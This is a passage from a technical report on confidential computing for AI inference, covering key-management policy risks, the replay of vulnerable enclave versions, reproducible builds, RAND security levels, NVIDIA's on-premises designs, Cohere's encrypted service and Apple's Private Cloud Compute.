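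The attacker gets the weights by changing the KMS's policy, which the KMS then enforces correctly. He doesn't need to break a TEE or forge a measurement. Anyone who can edit the policy, or grant the right to edit it, can therefore get the weights. These people are part of the trusted computing base, though no attestation report lists them.

The cloud provider operates the KMS, so it could bypass the policy without stealing a login. A model owner who adopted TEEs because they distrust the provider gains much less from them if the provider also controls the key.

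If the KMS runs on the model owner's own machine, an attacker can't use the cloud account to edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong, because the machine also has administrators whom an attacker can bribe or deceive. Requiring two people to approve each change would make either arrangement safer. The model owner also has to write code that cloud providers have already written and tested. A mistake in the signature check, for example, could let an attacker's program pass for the approved one.

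Putting the KMS inside the TEE removes the human administrator from the path to the key, but makes the key harder to preserve. Some VM-based TEEs have no persistent storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart. The KMS could instead run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory, but if every copy stopped, the weights could no longer be decrypted. Updates are also difficult because a new version of the software has a new measurement, so the old version needs a rule for passing the key to it. Whoever controls that rule has much the same power as the cloud administrator in the example.

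Wherever the KMS runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to log every decryption of the weights. For particularly dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the KMS offline by default. A server needs the data key only when it loads the model, and may then run for weeks without needing it again. If the operator connects the KMS only for those loads, an attacker with stolen credentials usually can't reach it. However, recovery is slower because a server that crashes has to wait for a person or an automatic procedure to reconnect the KMS.

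### Retiring old keys and old software

Rotating the wrapping key takes little computation because the KMS only unwraps the data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it with a new one, leaving the terabyte of ciphertext unchanged. Rotation limits how much a single compromised key can expose. For the same reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key.

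Rotation does not help if a thief already has the data key. The model owner then has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key, but a thief who copied the old ciphertext can still read it. A thief without any key can also keep the ciphertext and wait for a KMS breach or an advance in codebreaking. Storing encrypted weights in cheap, lightly guarded storage is therefore less safe than it looks, at least for models that will still be valuable in ten years.

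Old software needs more attention, because a TEE running a retired version can still pass attestation. Suppose version 1 of the loader has a bug that lets an attacker take over the program by sending a malformed message. The operator installs version 2 on every server but leaves version 1's measurement in the KMS policy. An attacker who controls a host starts version 1 again. The chip is genuine, the signature is valid and the measurement is on the approved list, so the KMS releases the data key. The attacker then uses the bug to read the weights from inside the TEE.

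Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", using "enclave" for any kind of TEE. The remedy is to remove the old measurement from the policy as soon as the replacement works. A policy that accepts any program signed by the developer also needs a minimum version number, because the signature on version 1 remains valid. Removing the old measurement only blocks future releases of the key to version 1. Servers already running version 1 have the weights in memory, so the operator has to shut them down separately.

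### Matching the program to its source code

A measurement in a KMS policy identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy, so the parties need to read its source code. The model owner and the service provider can share the code and check it for anything malicious the other has added, or publish it so that the data owner can check it too.

The parties then have to verify that the binary was built from the code they read. Whoever builds the program, or an intruder in the build environment, could add a few lines that copy prompts or weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer three ways to deal with this.

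With a reproducible build, every party can compile the source and compare its result with the published binary. If the two match bit for bit, it does not matter who built the copy that runs. The model owner can also calculate the expected measurement and put it into the KMS policy without relying on anyone else's figure. To make a build reproducible, developers must remove every source of variation from compiling the program, assembling the container with its libraries, and packaging the result as an image for the TEE. Bazel, an open-source build tool, can do this for Google's Confidential Space, a service that runs containers in confidential VMs.

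If the build is not reproducible, analysts can compare the binary with the source using tools such as BinDiff. This is weaker than checking a reproducible build, which gives a yes or no answer, because an analyst may miss a small malicious change among many harmless differences.

The parties can also use a program that an outside organisation or an open-source project has built and checked. This saves them work, but the outside organisation still has to use one of the other two methods, and the parties have to verify that it did.

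A reproducible build won't expose a compromised compiler if everyone uses the same one, because everyone gets the same compromised binary. The build tools can also be easier to attack than the TEE. A 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showed that build utilities for Intel's SGX came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend vetting the tools and starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the program needs. Numerical libraries such as PyTorch are hard to leave out, and any flaw in them endangers the TEE.

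### What Anthropic was building

Anthropic wrote in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), the post that accompanied the white paper, that it was "working on a system based on this design". It described the work as early and did not commit to any product.

Anthropic's version puts a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine. The rest of the inference server uses the loader as if it were an accelerator. It sends the loader encrypted data and programs to run, and gets encrypted results back. The loader accepts only programs signed by an internal build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Engineers can therefore change most of the inference software often without changing the part that handles plaintext.

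The root of trust is a Trusted Platform Module, a component that records measurements as a machine starts. A key server checks these measurements before releasing decryption keys. The weights are plaintext only in the loader and the accelerator. Prompts are exposed at one more point, a separate server that decrypts each request, converts it into tokens and encrypts it again before passing it on.

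The design's main gap is that it does not protect Anthropic from the cloud provider, which the white paper sets as a goal. Memory encryption would protect the loader from a malicious hypervisor, but Anthropic considered the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators too immature. For the time being, it planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings. In this form, the system still guards against intruders and against mistakes in Anthropic's own software.

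Users get limited assurance too, because Anthropic reviews the code, signs it and runs the key server. Anthropic wrote that it was exploring ways for outside parties to validate the code and run their own key servers. That would be a substantial improvement, because Anthropic could no longer change the rules alone.

Anthropic was unusual in focusing such a system on protecting weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, both in use, are designed to hide users' requests. In late 2025, OpenAI put client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages on its long-term roadmap, also to protect users' privacy.

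### What security levels 4 and 5 require

How much of this protection a laboratory needs depends on who might try to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Security level 5 (SL5) should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, and SL4 is meant for somewhat less powerful state attackers. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents the white paper as a more detailed version of the report's brief guidance on confidential computing. The company's head, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the white paper is not an independent endorsement of it.

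Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND requires of a TEE at these two levels:

- The TEE has protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored confidentially inside the TEE.
- The developers specify the TEE's code in advance, and it is audited and signed. The audit has to establish that the code uses the weights only for the model's work and does not leak them.

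The white paper's design can meet the code requirement through its build process. The key requirement rules out a KMS in the cloud or on the model owner's machine, leaving only a KMS inside the TEE, which is the hardest of the three to build. No software can meet the requirement for physical protection. NVIDIA's threat model excludes the more elaborate physical attacks, and Anthropic's plan leaves building security to its compute providers.

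TEEs are also only one part of these levels. RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, it also calls for formal verification of critical hardware components and for answers that always take the same time to compute, so that timing reveals nothing. SL5 allows no backup route for recovering keys, so losing a key would mean losing the weights it protects.

In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that confidential computing was not ready for production. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but they disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to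 reach SL5.

#### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from AI laboratories, data-centre companies and government, published a first draft standard in March 2026. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

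The standard keeps the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is a group of machines in a single building, on a network with no outside connection, and is not a TEE. The machines run only tested and signed code. Critical operations on the models need two people's approval, which would have stopped the lone administrator in the Amazon example.

A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to hold even if everything else fails. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than eleven days. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit has a serious drawback, because larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model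 across several sites.

The draft sets requirements for accelerators that current products don't meet. Weights should be encrypted at their origin and decrypted only inside the accelerator, as in the single-TEE version of the white paper's design. The accelerator should block host access on its own, encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist tampering with its cores and memory. Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE on the CPU. A flaw in the CPU could also undermine the GPU's protection.

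They also point out that signing code does not stop an attacker from combining authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the accelerator's firmware attest to the order of tasks. It also leaves the CPU out of the trusted computing base. The alternative is to merge the model's operations into a few larger GPU programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This does not require the chip manufacturer's help, but it makes the laboratory's software more complicated.

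The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its most capable models internally, to automate its research. A model that answers customers over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connection. RAND recommended developing a new kind of device for that case, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks use to guard keys. Such a module performs operations with a key without revealing it, and the new device would do the same with a model's weights.

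## Running a proprietary model on a customer's servers

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architectures are blueprints, each with a tested combination of parts, for running a proprietary model on servers that the customer controls, whereas the white paper's main examples used rented cloud machines. NVIDIA has written one for virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across a cluster of servers.

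A company that wants to use a leading model today usually sends its data to the model owner's API, because the owner won't hand over the weights. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the virtual-machine version describes an alternative in which the owner sends encrypted weights to the customer, the customer's data stays on site, and the customer depends less on metered API prices. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this alternative because it sells the GPUs and charges for production use of their confidential features.

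Here the customer is the data owner and usually also the service provider, because its own staff administer the machines. Prompts are easier to protect because they never leave the customer's premises, but weights are harder to protect because the customer, who should not see them, owns the hardware.

### Two ways to package the model

In the virtual-machine form, the model owner builds a complete guest image with the model server, an attestation client, GPU libraries and little else. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires the image to disable SSH and other interactive logins, so the customer's administrators can start the machine but can't log in to it.

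Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which it groups into pods. Ordinary pods on the same server share its operating system kernel. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, instead uses another project, Kata Containers, to start each pod in its own small confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, existing applications can run this way without being rewritten.

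The Kubernetes control plane can normally run commands in any container, and here it belongs to the untrusted host. An agent inside each VM therefore checks the host's requests against a fixed policy and can refuse, for example, to open a shell in the container. NVIDIA warns that the host can manipulate ordinary environment variables and storage volumes despite this policy. If a model server reads its log collector's address from such a variable, the host can redirect the logs.

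The model owner also builds less of the system in this form. It supplies the container image, while NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* assigns the guest system beneath the image to the supplier of the confidential computing software and the platform operator, who runs the cluster. The model owner therefore has to check measurements of software that others chose.

### From encrypted files to a running service

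NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a deployment of the virtual-machine form, and the Kubernetes form follows much the same order.

1. The model owner builds and signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the measurements it accepts. It loads the key and the policy into a KMS on the customer's site.

2. The platform operator prepares the firmware and the host, switches the GPUs to confidential mode and launches the VM. In the Kubernetes form, the VM itself fetches and unpacks the container image, so the host never handles the contents in plaintext.

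3. The verifier issues a nonce. The attestation client in the VM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU, adds the guest's measurements and binds everything to the nonce.

4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. It rejects unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in the wrong state.

5. The key broker, the part of the KMS that answers requests for keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded. If the policy allows it, the broker sends the key to the VM over a secure channel.

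6. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

7. The model server starts accepting encrypted web requests from approved callers.

Confidential Containers divides steps 3 to 5 among several programs. An Attestation Agent in the pod's VM sends the evidence to the Key Broker Service, which forwards it to an Attestation Service. A third service supplies the reference values, and the three services form a package called Trustee. If the evidence passes, the broker returns a token, which the agent uses to request a particular key. The broker fetches the key from a KMS and delivers it to a program in the VM that passes it to the container. In RFC 9334's terms, the Attestation Service is the verifier and the Key Broker Service is the relying party.

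### Who runs the verifier and the key broker

For the virtual-machine form, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses two products from the security company Fortanix, one for attestation and one for storing and releasing keys. Fortanix can host both products for trials and managed services, while customers who manage production systems themselves use a set-up that Fortanix supports. NVIDIA wants the model owner to control the key policy and the customer to control the infrastructure.

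That division is hard to maintain when the KMS is in the customer's building. As in the white paper's Amazon example, anyone who can edit the policy can get the weights without breaking a TEE. The model owner therefore needs a KMS that the customer's staff cannot administer, running on hardware that protects the keys from anyone who has physical possession of the machine. NVIDIA assigns enforcement of the policy to a "key-release authority" that has no administrative access to the hosts by default, but lets each deployment decide who that authority is.

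In the Kubernetes form, NVIDIA has the platform operator help configure Trustee, although the operator must not get the key. NVIDIA's draft installation guide requires Trustee to run "in a trusted environment", which for a model owner has to mean one that the customer does not control. Yet NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows for a broker inside the customer's cluster. The cluster's administrators could then take the key from the broker, unless the broker ran in a TEE that the model owner had checked.

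NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of the Kubernetes architecture in May 2026, and the Kubernetes edition of its *Reference Implementations* describes it as validated for production in regulated industries. But NVIDIA's *Attestation* page does not cover how to deploy a production attestation service and refers readers to the open-source project. The configuration template also leaves the operator to set up backup copies of Trustee and the connection to an external KMS. A buyer therefore still has to design the part that controls access to the weights.

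### Sites without an internet connection

To check a GPU, a verifier needs NVIDIA's signed reference measurements and current information on revoked certificates. By default, Trustee sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks it online. A disconnected site can't download the measurements and revocation information or reach the service.

The operator can store the reference measurements on site beforehand and use a local verifier. NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, an attestation service that runs on the customer's premises and caches the measurements and revocation data. The service is available only under an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Kubernetes, planned to provide its own Trustee instructions for connected and disconnected sites, but its support for confidential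 GPUs was still a technology preview when NVIDIA released version 1.0.0.

A disconnected verifier relies on stored data, so if NVIDIA revokes a certificate, the verifier keeps accepting it until someone brings in the new list. An early expiry date shortens that delay, but NVIDIA's acceptance tests require attestation to fail once the data has expired, so the model can't restart if the operator misses a refresh. A model owner will generally want a shorter expiry period than the customer does.

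The KMS and the encrypted weights also have to be on site. The model owner can't connect to the KMS to remove an old measurement or disable a key, so it has to send the change and trust someone at the site to install it. If the change would end the customer's access, the customer has a strong incentive to delay installing it.

### Updates, old images and expired licences

The key-release authority has to approve every update to a measured component before the new image can get the production key. This also applies to the customer's maintenance, because new host firmware changes the attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new reference values before keys are released again. If a customer installs an urgent firmware patch before those values are ready, the model may no longer start.

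Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the operator may relaunch or replace the VM to restore service in an emergency, but still gets no keys and no way to log in. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker withholds the key until the authority approves the new measurement.

In its lifecycle appendix, NVIDIA also tells operators to "preserve rollback values", meaning the measurements of the previous image, so that they can undo a failed update. If the active policy still accepts those measurements, the customer can start the old image from disk. This reopens the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". It is safer to store old measurements outside the active policy and restore one only for an approved rollback. NVIDIA does not specify which practice it means or when operators should remove the old values.

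When a customer's licence ends, the model owner can disable the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test that decryption then fails "during boot or startup". The test does not cover a server that is already running, which no longer needs the key. The customer controls the power supply, so it could keep using the model until the server restarts. NVIDIA's emergency procedure has the same limit, because it stops the release of keys but does not shut down running servers.

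The model owner can close this gap in its own software. For example, the image could require fresh permission from the key broker every day and erase the weights if none arrived. The customer could not remove that check without changing the measurement. Fortanix's attestation service sends regular "heartbeats" that operators can monitor, but NVIDIA does not say that a missed heartbeat stops the model.

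If the key broker or the KMS fails, new servers must report the error and not start. Running servers should continue, but one that crashes during the outage cannot restart until the failed service is restored. Permanent loss of the KMS is less serious here than in the white paper's design with the KMS inside the TEE, provided the model owner has kept its own copy of the model, because the owner can then encrypt the weights again and deliver them with a new key.

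### What NVIDIA's designs do not cover

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists six remaining risks besides the operator's ability to switch the service off. NVIDIA does not say whom each would harm, so the second and third columns below are inferences from how the designs work.

| Risk not covered | Who is mainly exposed | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious guest image from the model owner | The customer | Source review, reproducible builds and limits on outgoing traffic |
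| Vulnerable inference code | Both | A small image and fast updates |
| An application that logs prompts or answers | The customer | Code review and control over where logs go |
| A compromised attestation or key-release administrator | Mainly the model owner | Approval by two people for every policy change |
| Side channels, such as timing that reveals data | Both | Firmware updates and machines not shared with strangers |
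| Physical attack | Mainly the model owner | Inspections, or a building run by a third party |

The model owner's image puts the customer at risk because the customer can't look inside the running VM. NVIDIA argues that the two sides need not review each other's source code if they agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules, though it accepts that sensitive deployments may need a review. An agreement on network connections only partly replaces a code review. The customer's firewall can limit where the VM sends data, but the customer can't read the encrypted traffic, and a permitted destination could be a server that the model owner controls. A customer with valuable secrets should insist on reading the code or block all outside connections.

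Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a version in which the model owner checks the attestation before releasing the key, and the user checks it before sending data. This was exploratory work with the open-source project Tinfoil, and Red Hat did not present it as a supported product.

#### When the attacker owns the building

Threat models for confidential computing generally exclude most physical attacks, so NVIDIA says in its overview that Kubernetes hosts "should be in physically secure datacenters". NVIDIA also promises "absolute IP protection from the host" in the same overview, but this can only refer to attacks through the host's software.

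In a public cloud, a customer who wants to steal a model's weights has to get past the cloud provider's physical security to reach the machine. On its own site, the customer controls that security and can attach probes to a server's memory. The TEE.fail attack showed in 2025 that tapping memory in this way is practical. The customer can take the machine out of service for a month, practise on spare ones and bring in specialists without anyone outside the company noticing. Attestation won't necessarily reveal the tampering, because it measures firmware and software, not the wires around the chip.

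An attacker also needs to succeed only once, because a stolen copy of the weights runs on any suitable hardware and the model owner can't recall it. Each additional customer site therefore gives attackers another opportunity to steal the same model.

NVIDIA's designs still make theft much harder. They should stop an administrator who copies a disk or dumps the memory, and an intruder who takes over the host. That may be enough if the customer is a bank with a reputation to protect and no laboratory for attacking the hardware, but it is not enough if a well-funded state would want the model and can put pressure on the customer.

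### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, uses the same kind of hardware mainly to protect its customers' prompts. In its Model Vault Encrypted service, Cohere runs the model on a dedicated system for each customer. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read prompts or answers during inference.

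The model runs in a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The TEE generates its own encryption keys, and the customer's program encrypts each request so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the program first checks the attestation and refuses to connect if the environment is not genuine or runs unexpected code. Cohere uses the passport model, with Intel Trust Authority as the verifier. Intel's service can call NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU.

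In NVIDIA's designs, a successful attestation releases the model owner's key, while in Cohere's it releases the customer's prompt. The customer therefore has to know what the software does, so Cohere says it makes the container images open source and the VM image reproducible. Cohere lists itself among the parties the customer need not trust, but that holds only if the customer, or someone the customer trusts, reads the code and repeats the build. Some firmware from the hardware vendors and the cloud platform remains closed, as Cohere acknowledges, and the customer still has to trust Intel's service to evaluate the evidence.

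Cohere also excludes side channels and attacks that need deep physical access, but here the exclusion mainly affects the customer's prompts. The cloud provider's staff are closest to the machines, but they have less to gain than someone trying to steal the weights, because a successful attack would expose only one customer's requests while it lasted. They would also have to carry it out in a building where colleagues might notice. An observer can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they go to. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep that traffic within its own network.

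## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features of iPhones, iPads and Macs. It handles requests too demanding for the device. As in Cohere's service, the user's device encrypts each prompt so that only an attested server can read it. Apple also designed PCC so that the company cannot tell which user sent a request.

Users do not choose when their requests go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, checked which tasks leave the device under macOS 15.4. Proofreading and rewriting ran locally, while summarising a text or an email went to PCC. The operating system does not show users when a task is sent to PCC, and it has no setting for using local models only.

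Apple launched PCC in 2024 on servers built around its own chips, and extended it to Google Cloud in June 2026. On Apple's servers, the protected environment is the whole server, which Apple calls a node, rather than a confidential VM on an untrusted host. Apple has removed the tools administrators would normally use to look inside the server.

### The five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement, lists five requirements for the system.

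Stateless computation means a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in a log. The inference process deletes a request's data once the request is finished. A bug could still leave some behind, so the node periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, also generates new random encryption keys for the data volume at every restart and does not keep the old ones, so anything written to that volume before the restart becomes unreadable.

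Apple's second requirement, enforceable guarantees, is that technical limits should protect the data, rather than promises about how staff behave. Its example of the risk is a load balancer that decrypts traffic and logs thousands of requests during troubleshooting. PCC's load balancers never get the keys, so they can't log readable requests. Each node runs only code on a list signed by Apple, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. This rules out just-in-time compilation, which creates machine code as a program runs and which much Python-based AI software uses for speed. Apple instead wrote the software that controls inference in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors. *PCC*, a 2024 review of the announcement by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that the GPU code is probably in Metal, which lacks this protection, and that some Apple GPUs had a flaw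 that let one program read another's language-model output.

Apple bans privileged runtime access, so its engineers cannot bypass these protections, even during an outage. The nodes have no remote shell, debugger or general-purpose logging, and only predefined, audited logs and metrics can leave them. As a result, Apple has less insight into its own service. Trail of Bits adds that the machine-learning staff may not notice when users' requests drift away from the model's training data.

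Non-targetability means that an attacker who wants one person's data has to compromise the system broadly, which Apple would probably notice. Apple's threat model includes attackers who have physical access and can defeat some of the hardware's protections, whereas NVIDIA and Cohere exclude the more elaborate physical attacks. Apple does not claim to stop every such attack, but it tries to make large attacks expensive and to keep small ones from being useful against a chosen victim.

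To make large attacks expensive, Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components at the factory before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again in the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in that node's Secure Enclave. Users' devices send data only to nodes with a valid certificate. Apple also prevents its own routing equipment from identifying which user sent each request, to make small attacks useless.

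The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run it. Apple records the measurements of every release in a transparency log, a public record whose entries it cannot remove without detection. It promises to publish the matching binaries within 90 days, or sooner if the related software updates are already out.

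### One request, from phone to server

PCC has to establish that a request comes from a genuine Apple device without learning which one. It does this with blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it. In the textbook RSA version, the service has a public key (N, e) and a private exponent d. The phone takes the token m, chooses a random number r and sends the product m × r^e. All calculations are modulo N. The service signs by raising the product to the power d:

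(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

The phone divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m. The service has received neither m nor m^d, so it cannot recognise the token when the phone uses it later. The standard version that Apple follows also hashes and pads the token first.

A request then proceeds as follows.

1. The phone identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service, which checks that it is eligible and blindly signs a long-lived token. Apple knows who is asking at this point, but takes no part in the later steps with that knowledge.

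2. The phone presents the long-lived token to a different Apple service and receives a batch of one-time tokens, again blindly signed. Macs aim to keep about 50 in stock, and these expire after roughly 12 hours, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found in *Too Private to Tell* (2026). Apple also enforces its usage limits here. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token.

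3. The phone asks for a server. A load balancer returns a small group of nodes that are likely to be free. It knows which model the phone needs, but nothing about the user.

4. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the transparency log. In RFC 9334's terms, the phone is both verifier and relying party.

5. The phone encrypts the prompt and wraps the key with the public keys of the nodes that passed. This is envelope encryption, with the nodes in place of a KMS. The long-lived token travels inside the encrypted part and a one-time token outside it.

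6. A relay run by another company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, forwards the request without the phone's network address. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request, still encrypted, to a node.

7. The node unwraps the key, decrypts the prompt, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the request's data.

The relay uses Oblivious HTTP and also carries the traffic in steps 2 and 3. The relay company sees the phone's IP address but cannot read the request, which Apple's servers handle without seeing the address. To link a request to an address, someone would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's servers, or the two companies would have to share their records.

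### What a compromised node reveals

Because the phone wraps the key for only a few nodes, one compromised node can decrypt only a small share of all requests. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes and the phone picks 10 at random for each request. One compromised node could decrypt at most 0.1 per cent of requests. Someone who sends 1,000 requests would still have a 63 per cent chance that at least one was exposed (1 − 0.999^1000). But the attacker could not choose that person in advance and would not know whose request it was.

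The prompt itself may identify the user. Trail of Bits notes that Apple can strip identifying details from the metadata but not from the text the model must process. An email, for example, usually contains the names of its sender and recipient.

A compromised node could also identify requests from the same phone, because each one contains the same long-lived token until the phone replaces it. Dittmar and colleagues found that the one-time token can also be linked to the long-lived token, because it contains a hash of the long-lived token combined with a random value called a salt. Anyone with both tokens and the salt can confirm that the tokens match, but Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request. Keeping requests unlinked therefore depends on nodes not retaining the data they receive. Even if requests are linked, the tokens do not reveal the user's name.

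An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could try to send more traffic to a bad node. Apple says outsiders can detect this by statistically auditing which nodes are selected. Trail of Bits doubts this, because such an attacker could fake the statistics unless the auditors collected them from the network. The attacker would still need something that identifies the victim, such as an address from the relay.

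### What researchers found when they looked

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple released in October 2024 for checking its claims about PCC. A Virtual Research Environment lets researchers run, test, modify and debug the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Other tools check that the transparency log is consistent and download the binaries for each release. Apple also published a Security Guide and offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on PCC.

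Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software that connects users' devices to PCC, on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2, and confirmed that it follows the PCC protocol. They also put thousands of test questions to the model between December 2025 and March 2026 and saw no sign that earlier requests influenced its answers. That fits Apple's claim that it stores nothing, though a server could store prompts without using them.

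The servers' token checks were looser than Apple's documentation stated. A Mac could use tokens that Apple had issued to another Mac, and some one-time tokens worked between two and five times. The nodes also accepted long-lived tokens with an invalid signature. The researchers reported this to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the checks. These gaps weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much, but they do not let anyone read another person's prompts.

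Zhou and colleagues showed that the same weakness could let a malicious program on a victim's Mac steal the tokens. An attacker could then use Apple Intelligence on another Mac and use up the victim's daily allowance. The victim might notice only that the service had become unavailable, and could not cancel the tokens. Apple confirmed the problem, paid a bounty and, in macOS 26.2, moved the tokens to storage that only software with Apple's approval should be able to read. The researchers think a determined attacker could still get around this mitigation, and reported in April 2026 that Apple was working on further patches.

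Anonymity makes this hard to fix. An ordinary service can detect that an account is being used from two countries, but Apple has deliberately given up the information needed to do so. The alternative is to tie each token cryptographically to one device without letting the servers recognise the device. *OpenPcc* cites the theft as evidence that users of current services have to trust the operator, but this evidence is weak because the attack starts on the user's own computer and does not expose prompts to Apple.

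A more serious flaw affected the nodes. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of a security company, received $150,000 for it, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that the flaw let him write files on a server with the highest privileges and divert data related to users' AI requests to his own machine. Attestation offers little protection against a flaw like this because the vulnerable program is the one that Apple signed and logged.

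### Apple as operator and root of trust

Apple makes the chips for its own servers, issues the certificates, writes the software and runs the machines. *OpenPcc* considers this a basic defect because the company that vouches for the service is also the one the user wants protection from. Trail of Bits similarly notes that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

The transparency log partly addresses this objection. Users' devices would reject software that copied prompts until Apple put its measurement in the public log, and Apple would then have to give researchers the binary. Apple also could not target one suspect or journalist with a secret version, because it could not steer that person's requests to it. But Apple has up to 90 days to release the binary, so bad software could run for that long before anyone outside could examine it, and the log deters cheating mainly because researchers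 would eventually find out.

The log does not protect against a false certificate. Apple could certify a key held outside any Secure Enclave and use it to sign the measurements of a release in the log. A phone would then receive a valid certificate and matching measurements, and would send its prompt to a machine that could be running any software. The observer who monitors the certification of nodes is meant to prevent this, and Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the process. These checks are useful, but the user has to trust the people who carried them out, and Apple chose the auditor.

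Apple also writes the phone software that performs the checks. An update could weaken them, though researchers can examine that software too, as Dittmar and colleagues did.

### Binaries without all of their source

Apple publishes every production binary but only part of the source code, under a limited licence, so nobody outside Apple can carry out the reproducible-build check that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. The published source includes the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter for logs that leave a node. Dittmar and colleagues add that Apple has removed the symbols (the names of functions and variables) from the binaries, which makes them harder to understand.

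In Apple's defence, researchers who study the binary see exactly what the servers run and do not have to trust a compiler. Apple helps them by providing a research environment and unencrypted copies of the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware. However, reverse engineering is slow, and a small backdoor is easier to miss in machine code than in readable source.

Even with the source code, researchers would need to know how Apple configures its servers. The published code includes a check on the long-lived token's signature, but the servers failed to enforce it. Zhou and colleagues found that a setting, off by default, determines whether a failed check stops the request. *OpenPcc* aims for a design that anyone can rebuild from source, on hardware from several manufacturers.

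### The extension to Google Cloud

Apple built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini. For tasks such as complex reasoning and using software tools, it now also runs models on Google's servers. There, Intel TDX isolates the confidential VMs, and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs run in confidential mode. Google's Titan security chip checks that each machine starts with the right firmware. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel and that the companies have not disclosed the capacity or regions involved.

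Google now operates the machines but does not decide what runs on them. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, users' devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The five requirements are unchanged, though Apple has to meet them without its own chips.

#### Why confidential computing is not enough

A standard confidential VM leaves the host outside the trusted computing base, so the cloud provider can run any software on the host. This works as long as the hardware barrier holds, but a host administrator is well placed to look for side channels, such as the timing differences that Gu and colleagues measured on the H100.

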